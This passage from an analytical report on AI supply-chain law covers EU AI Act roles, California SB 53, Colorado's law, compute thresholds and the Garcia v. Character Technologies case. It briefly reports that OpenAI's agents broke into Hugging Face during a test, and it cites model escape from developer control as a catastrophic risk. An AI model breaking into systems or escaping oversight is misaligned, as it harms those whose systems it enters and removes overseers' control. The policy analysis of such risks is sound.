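- **Risk ownership:** managing the risk itself.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the people who manage the risk and checking their work.
- **Risk assurance:** giving the company's leaders independent evidence of whether its measures are adequate.

The developer has to give the people with these tasks enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage a healthy attitude to risk. Uber's test programme in Tempe would have failed such a commitment because it had no safety division. But Commitment 8 applies only within the company, so a developer could fill all four positions with excellent people who don't know where a particular hospital's doctors record allergies.

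### Duties that come with a role

For AI systems, the heaviest duties depend on the use. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under listed EU safety laws and needs assessment by an outside body, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or prioritising emergency patients.

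The Act assigns most duties to the system's "provider", normally the company that developed it and sells it under its own name. The provider has to manage risks, use suitable data, write instructions, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. It must also monitor the system after the sale.

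A deployer, such as a hospital, has to follow the system's instructions, monitor its performance and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. It also has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not list time among these requirements, so a hospital with ten-minute appointments could claim to have met them all, unless a regulator decided that support includes enough time to check.

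The Act also bans a few practices outright, and its newest ban sets different duties for providers and deployers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider may not sell a system intended to make such images, nor one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably makes them. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images.

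If this ban had applied a year earlier, xAI could not have excused the nude images from Grok's website just by blaming users. The ban would not have covered most of the bikini pictures on X, however, because its rule on intimate images applies only to exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. The Omnibus also addresses the problem that an image model has no way to determine whether the person depicted has consented. According to its preamble, a system intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

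A party's role can change after a product has gone on sale. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three events that make a deployer, distributor or other third party the provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

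The original provider then loses that status for this system but has to help the new provider. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

### Four changes to the doctors' notes software

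The table applies these rules to the software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer keeps its duties for the underlying model in all four cases. The Act's duties for high-risk products will apply only from the dates given below.

| Change | Assumed risk class | Who has a high-risk provider's duties? | What must others do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder connects the model to its software | Not high-risk, because the software is an administrative aid | Nobody | The developer documents the model |
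| The builder lightly fine-tunes the model | Still not high-risk | Nobody | The developer's duties do not pass to the builder |
| The hospital puts its own name on the software | Already high-risk, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | The hospital, unless a contract allocates the duties differently | The builder helps the hospital to comply |
| The hospital uses the summaries to rank emergency patients | Not high-risk before, but high-risk in triage | The hospital | The builder helps, unless it had ruled out high-risk use |

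The first assumption may be wrong. The builder may sell the software as a way to save reading time, but doctors will use the summaries to decide on treatment, so it might count as a medical device. If it does not, nobody has a duty under the Act to test whether the summaries leave out allergies, and the penicillin accident could happen even if all the parties complied fully. The builder and the hospital would only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

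If the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment, the builder's ordinary work has to include managing the risk that a summary leaves out an allergy. The patient's protection therefore depends partly on how the builder describes its product, although the doctor would rely on the summary just as much either way.

### How much retraining makes a new provider

A builder that fine-tunes a model may become a model developer itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* limit this to those who make significant modifications. The indicative threshold for a significant modification is a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the original developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the builder would have to use more than 10²⁵ to become the provider of the modified model.

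A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, in the data. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and the builder trains it once on 50 million tokens of doctors' notes. That takes about

6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is roughly 1/330,000 of the threshold. To cross it, the builder would need about 17 trillion tokens, far more than any hospital's files contain. A builder that cannot find out or estimate how much computing the developer used compares its own figure with a third of 10²⁵ operations if the model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it does not. Anyone who does cross the threshold has to document only the modification, not the whole model.

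The one-third test can produce odd results. A company that retrains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations becomes its provider if the original training took 5 × 10²⁴. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵, and the model is therefore probably more capable, the same retraining does not make the company its provider. The test reasonably measures how much of the finished model is the modifier's own work, but it is a poor guide to safety. The credit-assessment model in the *SafeTune* case study became unsafe after far less retraining than the test requires.

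The Act relies on its product duties to catch damage of this kind. A tool for assessing people's credit is usually high-risk, so its provider would have to test it for discrimination. The notes software falls outside both sets of rules if it is only an administrative aid, because the builder has changed the model too little to become the model's provider and the product is not risky enough under the Act to need an assessment.

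If the product is already high-risk, the builder must also determine whether the fine-tuning is a substantial modification of the system. A change is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, regardless of how much computing power it used. The same 3 × 10¹⁹ operations could therefore be a trivial change to the model but a substantial one to the product. If the builder made such a change, it would have to assess the product again, and if the hospital made it, the hospital would become the provider.

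### A new name and a new use

Rebranding the software affects the hospital's duties only if the software is already high-risk. The hospital would then become responsible for the technical documentation and risk management of a product it did not write. It would be wise to leave those duties with the builder by contract, which Article 25 allows for rebranding but does not mention for the other two events.

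Triage is a harder case because the hospital may not notice that its use of the summaries has changed. An emergency department might start reading them to save time and later use them to decide which patient to see first. Making the hospital the provider makes some sense, since it knows about the new use and the builder may not. But the hospital can do little to test the model, and the builder does not have to help if its terms rule out high-risk use.

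A sensible hospital would then either stop using the summaries this way or ask the builder for a proper triage product, which would make the builder the provider. The hospital might instead argue that a summary is only a preparatory task, which the Act can exempt from the high-risk class. The law firm Osborne Clarke's commentary *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this exemption could be narrower than many companies expect. The exemption is also unavailable for software that profiles people, and ranking patients by their health probably counts as profiling.

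### Written agreements with suppliers

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models by name to the list of covered supplies, which also includes data services, software tools and other components. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish their models openly. For the notes software, such an agreement could include the notice of updates that the builder did not have in June.

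A provider can only sign an agreement with a company it can identify. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes several chains in which it cannot. A builder may reach a model through a cloud host and have no contract with the developer. An AI agent may consult a search engine during a task without the search company knowing that its results are going into a high-risk system. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, and companies of this kind have an interest in narrow duties for suppliers.

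Schnurr recommends passing information along existing contracts. The provider would sign an agreement with each direct supplier, and each supplier would collect what it needed from its own suppliers. The provider could ask only for information connected to a specific legal duty, but could ask for more about components that strongly affect the system's risks. Suppliers could publish general facts, share test results in confidence, and show the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party.

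This would work better than asking a small medical software company to track down every contributor. But the information would arrive only if every company in the chain had a suitable contract, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not cover those earlier links. If the cloud host had no contractual right to notice of updates, it would have nothing to pass on to the builder.

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but a supplier would keep its duties if it marketed its component for such uses or knowingly accepted them. This seems right for a search engine provider that doesn't know who is using its results, but it is too generous to the developer of a general-purpose model, whose work affects every sentence of the summary. Schnurr's own measure is a component's influence on risk, and by that measure a builder should be able to ask the developer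 for a great deal. If all the leading developers ruled out high-risk use, builders would have to choose between using weaker models and breaking their suppliers' terms.

### What the Commission can enforce in December 2026

Article 25 belongs to the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed, so nobody yet has to sign these agreements.

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
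| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems for sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

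The Annex III duties were originally due on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them six days before that date, when it entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The Commission had requested the standards from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed two deadlines. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

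For the next year, the Act mostly puts pressure on model developers. The game between a developer and a builder suggests that regulating developers first is safer than regulating builders first, because a minimum standard for the developer alone did not reduce safety. But this order leaves the hazards that arise in a particular hospital to other laws.

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, who can use it to complain if they receive poor documentation.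 In November, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The Omnibus also changed who supervises the products built on these models. If one corporate group makes both the model and the product, the AI Office generally supervises both, with exceptions for some sectors that have their own supervisors. If separate companies make them, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the product. An investigation into the missing allergy would therefore need both authorities, because the June update came from the model's developer and the word limit came from the product's builder.

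A provider that has lawfully sold at least one copy of a high-risk system before its deadline can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. This means hospitals do not have to withdraw working software when the deadline passes, but it also rewards a builder that rushes a triage product to market in November 2027 and then avoids improving its design. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit for regulated products, such as medical devices, where existing product law gives at least equal protection.

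Companies still lack official guidance on much of this. In May the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and invited comments until July. Its list of planned documents, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification. No draft of either seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

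### Systems that keep changing

The missing guidelines matter because companies update AI systems constantly, while the test under the Act is whether a system still matches its original assessment. The second CERRE paper, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), describes a hospital with four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to set how sensitive its alarms are after the operation. The fourth uses the third system's warnings to help allocate beds.

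The first company releases an update that makes its risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The company planned for such updates in its conformity assessment, so this one is probably not a substantial modification. But suppose the alarm system monitors patients more closely when their estimated risk is above 5 per cent. If the update correctly lowers one patient's estimate from 6 to 4 per cent, the alarm becomes less sensitive for that patient. The alarm's maker chose the 5 per cent threshold using the old estimates, when a score of 4 per cent meant a healthier patient. The alarm itself has not changed, but it may now miss a deterioration that it would have caught before the update.

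The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after sale, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. This would give the alarm's maker a reason to examine the connection, but it would need to know about the update to act before patients were at risk. Schnurr finds that the Act mostly leaves open how companies should notify one another of changes. A third party that modifies a system does not appear to have any direct duty to tell the original provider.

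Small updates can also add up. If each of ten updates to the notes software lost 0.2 per cent of the recorded allergies, the builder might reasonably treat each as minor, yet together they would lose about 2 per cent. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of small changes has become substantial. Schnurr otherwise wants routine updates to remain outside the rules, so that companies do not delay improvements for fear of a new assessment. That concern is fair, and periodic checks would mostly address it, because companies could keep updating their products between checks.

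The comparison cannot be made for a general-purpose assistant, which has no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. A company might license a chatbot for all its staff, and the personnel department might gradually start using it to compare job applicants. At some point the use becomes high-risk without anyone having decided that it should. An AI agent with access to the company's files could also start comparing applicants on its own while pursuing a broader task.

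According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk class to connected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That helps to classify the agent, but its provider still has to be identified. The company that gives an agent access to its personnel files is a reasonable candidate, since it controls the agent's permissions and could have refused access. It would still need the agent's maker to disclose what the agent might do with that access.

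### Unequal parties

*Regulating AI Agents*, another critique of the Act, points out that the parties have unequal power and knowledge. This is a serious problem for a law that relies heavily on agreements between them. Even a builder that could bargain over a developer's standard terms might not know enough about the model to ask the right questions. The builder in the penicillin case, for instance, would have had to guess in spring that a future update might change how the model treated length limits.

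The Act offers the weaker party some help. Once Article 25(4) applies to a supplier, the two companies cannot agree to waive it. The AI Office may publish free model contract terms, and builders can already report poor documentation. But the terms will be voluntary, and a developer that dislikes a builder's demands can still refuse to supply its model for high-risk use. Developers' duties under Article 53 help a small builder more in this respect, because it does not have to bargain for them.

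Teichmann proposes dividing responsibility by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These criteria would often give a different result from Article 25. When the hospital rebrands the notes software, it benefits from the new name and can foresee how its doctors will use the summaries, but the builder still controls the code and is much more capable of testing it. Teichmann's criteria would therefore divide the duties between the two, whereas Article 25 makes the hospital the provider unless a contract allocates the duties differently.

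The division is fairer, but harder to apply before an accident. Each company could argue that another had more control or should have foreseen the problem. A regulator needs to know which company to contact about a missing conformity assessment, and Article 25 identifies one. Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability would be more useful for deciding what that company can demand from the others, and the AI Office could include these criteria in its model contract terms. In the rebranding case, those terms could require the builder to run the tests and the hospital to supply realistic patient files for them.

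## California and Colorado: choosing between models, companies and uses

The EU regulates both models and their uses in one law, whereas California's law focuses mainly on models and Colorado's mainly on uses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to companies that train the largest models, however those models are later used. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, no other state had regulated such developers directly. Colorado's law applies to software that influences important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, whatever model it contains. Neither law would have covered the penicillin accident, because the system involved was far too small for California's law and Colorado's exempts most hospital software.

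### California's line at 10²⁶ operations

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act's threshold is one-tenth as high, but it creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest. California counts later training as well as the original run, so a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the state's threshold if its developer then adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning.

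Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering such things as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. "Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which matters because a company may work with a model for months before selling it.

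A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The Act excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form. This is close to the test of marginal risk that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended.

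SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety. The developer writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds, which is the arrangement Singhal objects to. But if the developer breaks that framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Only large developers face these penalties. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the Act sets no fine.

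### What remains of Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators moved its start from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), and Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block it. xAI argued that the discrimination rules would force developers to make their models' outputs fit the state's preferred viewpoints (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, 2026). The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. In late April a judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on an injunction that xAI planned to request (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

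The court did not have to decide, because on 14 May the governor signed a replacement law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the replacement drops the duty of care for both developers and deployers. The remaining provisions mostly concern information. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated technology that "materially influences" decisions in seven fields, including employment, housing, lending and health care.

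The developer must give deployers instructions, a description of the software's intended uses and known limitations, and notice of updates likely to affect its output. A deployer must tell people that it uses such software. If the decision goes against somebody, the deployer has 30 days to explain what part the software played. That person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The new text does not require either company to test the software for discrimination or any other harm.

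Older laws against discrimination still apply, and the new Act requires courts hearing claims under them to divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to. For those uses, the Act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for discrimination the other had caused. Cobbe and colleagues described large providers whose standard terms disclaim liability, and this rule removes one of their advantages.

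| | California, SB 53 | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model | Developers and deployers of software that materially influences a listed kind of decision |
| Harm in view | A single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An unfavourable decision about one person |
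| Main duty | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it | Document the software and explain its part in unfavourable decisions |
| Size test | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, with penalties for large developers only | Attorney general, who until 2030 must usually allow 60 days to correct a violation |

Several provisions of Colorado's law exclude the hospital's notes software. The Act does not treat a summary for human review as a consequential decision unless the software adds an output, such as a score or recommendation, that influences the outcome. It also exempts most uses by health-care organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA and by their contractors, as well as medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration. The hospital would only have to give its patients a general notice that it uses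 advanced technologies.

Colorado's law would cover a version that scored job applicants. Its seller would have to tell the employer about an update like the one in June, but only "within a reasonable time", so the notice could arrive after the update. The company that trained the underlying model might have no duty. Colorado treats the maker of a component as a developer only if it intended or marketed the component for use in such software, and not if a customer used it that way without its knowledge.

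In August, the attorney general's draft rules added a role for companies in the middle of the supply chain. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), a "midstream developer" would have to obtain the documents for any covered decision software it built into its own product and pass them on. Schnurr recommended passing documents along the chain in this way in Europe. The requirement would usually still not cover a general-purpose model that nobody marketed for decisions. The rules were still an interim draft at the public hearing on 26 October.

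California regulates uses too, so the two states' approaches overlap more than these laws suggest. California's privacy rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that these rules cover only larger or data-heavy businesses, and only software that makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. Colorado's law has no such limits and applies even to nonprofits.

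### Frontier models below the line

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. This undermines California's threshold, because on those figures they are not frontier models under SB 53. For models below the threshold, the law does not require risk reports, though Anthropic regularly publishes them anyway, and it only encourages developers to report incidents.

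As with the EU's threshold, more efficient training lets equally capable models fall below a fixed limit. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, the threshold would have to fall to a ninth of its original level in two years to keep covering the same ability. Companies can also avoid the threshold by dividing the training between them. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another trains it further with 5 × 10²⁵. The finished model took 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, but under the Act a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10²⁶, so neither company appears to qualify.

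Compute thresholds can also cover harmless models. Critics often cite climate models, which need enormous computing power. SB 53 excludes these because it covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

California's legislators expected some of this, and wrote into the Act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the Act's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result.

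Training compute does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third, since Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. A test of the model's abilities would measure danger more directly, but the developer would learn the result only after training, and METR's trouble finding the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities shows how uncertain that result can be. The easiest change would be to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. This would cover some models that pose little danger, though the revenue test would exempt their smaller developers from most of the requirements.

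### Getting more from the same model

Even a low training threshold does not cover what happens after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues examined this problem in a June 2026 position paper. They call improvements that do not come from the base model or its standard training "non-model gains", and describe three main kinds.

An inference gain comes from more computing at the time of use, which lets a model reason for longer or make many attempts. Suppose an agent finds a working attack on a program in 5 per cent of its attempts, and a test shows when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

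1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

In practice, repeated attempts by one model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller, though it can still be large. Goemans and colleagues cite a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, when it used more computing on each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens.

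A systems gain comes from the scaffold, tools or specialised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for instance, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. An asset gain comes from something the developer does not have, such as a government's classified data. This gain is hard to measure because outsiders cannot test with secret material. But Goemans and colleagues point to research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. On such a task, a model trained with 10²³ operations could perform like one at California's threshold.

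| Kind of gain | Does SB 53 count it? | Who is best placed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | No, the Act counts only computing used for training | Whoever runs the model, such as a cloud host |
| Systems | A developer's own fine-tuning counts, but scaffolds and tools do not | The application builder |
| Assets | No, apart from any computing the developer uses to train on them | The owner of the asset, such as a defence ministry |

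Goemans and colleagues argue that application builders should share the duty to test for catastrophic risk when their systems are significantly more capable than the base model, for example coding assistants or general-purpose agents. These builders would evaluate their systems and add safeguards, much as model developers do now. The model's developer would tell them what its own tests did and did not cover. The case for sharing the duty is clearest in coding, cybersecurity and AI research. Most products, such as a language-learning app, are no more dangerous than the model inside them, so their builders would not need to run these tests.

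This division is sensible because the builder can test a scaffold that the developer has never seen. It is less clear how a regulator would find the few relevant builders among thousands, or how much improvement counts as "significant". Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would have less to do if builders did more, but the authors do want model developers to keep testing with standard scaffolds.

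They also consider the objection that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and other famous examples used models at or near the frontier, so a rule for those models would have covered them. They reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability with a good scaffold, even if the best results still need the best model. This is persuasive for cyberattacks, where anyone can copy a published scaffold for free. The small Qwen model is weaker evidence, since matching o3-mini does not make it dangerous.

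### Regulate uses

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators should generally target what AI does rather than how it is built. The same model can write a children's story and screen tenants, uses with almost no risks in common. A rule for the model has to ignore those differences, so regulators must base it on technical properties such as compute. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about context in safety tests, and this paper extends it to law.

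Their best evidence comes from farming. EU law regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce similar commercially useful traits. The resulting crops fell outside the rules even though they may have been as risky or riskier. A law based on the risks to consumers and fields would have covered both methods. AI developers could similarly avoid a law that depends on a number they control.

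Wang and colleagues also want regulators to look beyond AI to the whole "risk chain", the sequence of steps from a harmful intention to the harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs an idea, then a pathogen's genome, then a live organism, which they must grow, test and release. At each step, regulators would identify what makes progress difficult, check which existing laws depend on that difficulty, and ask whether AI reduces it. A model may replace months of reading, but the attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. Checking synthetic DNA orders can therefore stop an attack whichever model gave the advice. These checks would stop fewer attacks if AI found a recipe that used uncontrolled materials, so regulators have to repeat the analysis as models improve.

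However, deciding what counts as a use can be as hard as setting a threshold. Suppose a hiring manager sees that software has scored an applicant 62 out of 100, skims the application and rejects it. Colorado's attorney general proposed two tests for whether the score materially influenced the outcome. The first exempts the score only if its effect was trivial, and it counts against the employer that the manager saw the score first and then agreed with it. The second exempts the score if it was not a substantial factor, and the employer can cite the manager's expertise, authority and independent reading of the application. Byte Back judges the second test easier for companies to satisfy.

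Both versions presume in some circumstances that the software influenced the decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow that presumption. Applying a compute threshold does not require determining whether software influenced a manager's decision.

A more serious difficulty is that some dangers arise before a model is put to use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer had asked them to do anything. Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort under three conditions: rules about uses and consequences must be impractical for the risk; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the technical rule must outweigh its harms.

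Loss of control during development meets the first condition almost by definition, and the break-in makes the second easier to satisfy than it was when they wrote. SB 53 probably meets the third, because publishing a framework is a small burden compared with the harms it addresses. But the law's benefit shrinks with each capable model that falls below its threshold.

### Regulate companies

Rules can also apply to the organisation. *Entity-based regulation in frontier AI governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for this approach, and Goemans and colleagues take up the idea. An organisation's structure, incentives and culture affect how it handles risk, as Uber's lack of a safety division did in Tempe. A regulator could require internal reporting channels and a dedicated safety team, or go further and make companies register or obtain authorisation.

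A company-level rule is attractive mainly because it does not depend on whether any single model crosses a threshold. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations on each of ten models. SB 53 counts none of them, although the company has used 5 × 10²⁶ in all and its staff can apply what they learn from one model to the next. Kaplan's post also supports this approach, since it calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research even though single training runs have stayed small. The same staff also build the company's scaffolds and use its unreleased models, so one set of duties could cover models, scaffolds and internal use.

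SB 53 already takes this approach in part. Its protection for employees who report dangers covers all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the 10²⁶ threshold. An Anthropic engineer could therefore be protected for warning the state about a catastrophic risk from a smaller Claude model, provided that the engineer's job involved managing such risks and that Anthropic had trained at least one model above the threshold. The Act would still not require Anthropic to publish a report on the smaller model.

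The approach fails when the danger comes from an organisation that nobody has listed. A small group can download an open-weight model, build a scaffold and rent computing power for a week. It has no safety committee to inspect, and the company that trained the model may be in another country. Choosing companies by revenue leaves another gap, because a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing does not count as "large" in California. Spending on AI development would be a better measure, though harder to audit. Goemans and colleagues add that licences may protect established companies from competition, and that internal procedures can become formalities.

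### Regulate models

One argument for model rules is that they can apply earlier. A developer can train, test and use a dangerous model before anyone outside the company has an application for it, so a law that starts with the application arrives too late if the damage is irreversible. Another argument is that few companies can train such models, so a regulator can supervise them all, whereas Colorado's law may cover almost any employer or landlord in the state. Wang and colleagues, who are sceptical of model rules, accept that a compute threshold is measurable and makes clear whether a company has to comply. They also argue that these developers should not escape responsibility for harm further down the chain, because the developers keep control of what they release and have great market power.

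Supervising the leading models does not stop their abilities from appearing in other models. The UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were only four to eight months behind closed ones. If a leading model acquires a dangerous ability in January, people may be able to download a model with the same ability by autumn, perhaps with help from a better scaffold. A rule for the leading models would then provide a warning and a few months to prepare. That time is valuable if somebody uses it to repair software or screen DNA orders, which are measures aimed at the risk chain rather than the model.

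According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, the three major proposals before Congress in December 2026 all start with frontier AI and would let a Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would regulate models by requiring approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would also regulate companies by placing government evaluators inside them.

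The most useful change for California would be to place duties on any developer that spends enough on AI, and to stop using each model's compute to decide which models those duties cover. The developer would then assess every general-purpose model it trained or used internally, and test the more capable ones more deeply. The state would still need a separate rule for a builder whose scaffold turned a modest model into a dangerous agent. Colorado has the opposite problem. Its law covers employers and software sellers, but it requires them to explain a bad decision afterwards and no longer requires them to take care beforehand.

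## Garcia v. Character Technologies: liability for a part of a product

A person harmed by an AI company's product may be able to sue for compensation even where no statute requires the company to take precautions. The claim can extend to any company that contributed, including a supplier the victim has never heard of. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, its two founders, and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties settled before Garcia had to prove that claim.

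### The app and the companies behind it

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the facts as Garcia alleged them, because the companies had asked her to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge treats the claimant's allegations as true and asks only whether they would justify compensation if proved. The ruling therefore doesn't establish what any of the companies did.

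Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a language model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI about a year later. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google". Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024, it licensed the company's model and rehired both founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

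Users of the app talk to "Characters", chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. According to the complaint, the Characters imitated human hesitation, and many insisted that they were real people. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Setzer started using it in April 2023, and his mother alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and attributed his difficulties to social media. He died by suicide in February 2024 (ABA Journal, *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*).

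### Four legal routes

Garcia's lawyers used several legal theories, four of which could matter for other AI supply chains.

| Route | What the claimant must show | What Garcia alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The app is a product, its design was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The app did not check ages, its Characters imitated people, and users could not exclude indecent content |
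| Failure to warn | The lack of a warning caused the harm | She would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers |
| Making a component | The part was defective and caused the harm, or its maker substantially participated in building it into a product that became defective as a result | Google contributed the underlying technology and the computing that the app needed |
| Aiding another's wrong | Another party did wrong, and the defendant knew of it and gave substantial help | Google's own research had revealed the model's dangers, and Google still supplied tailored services |

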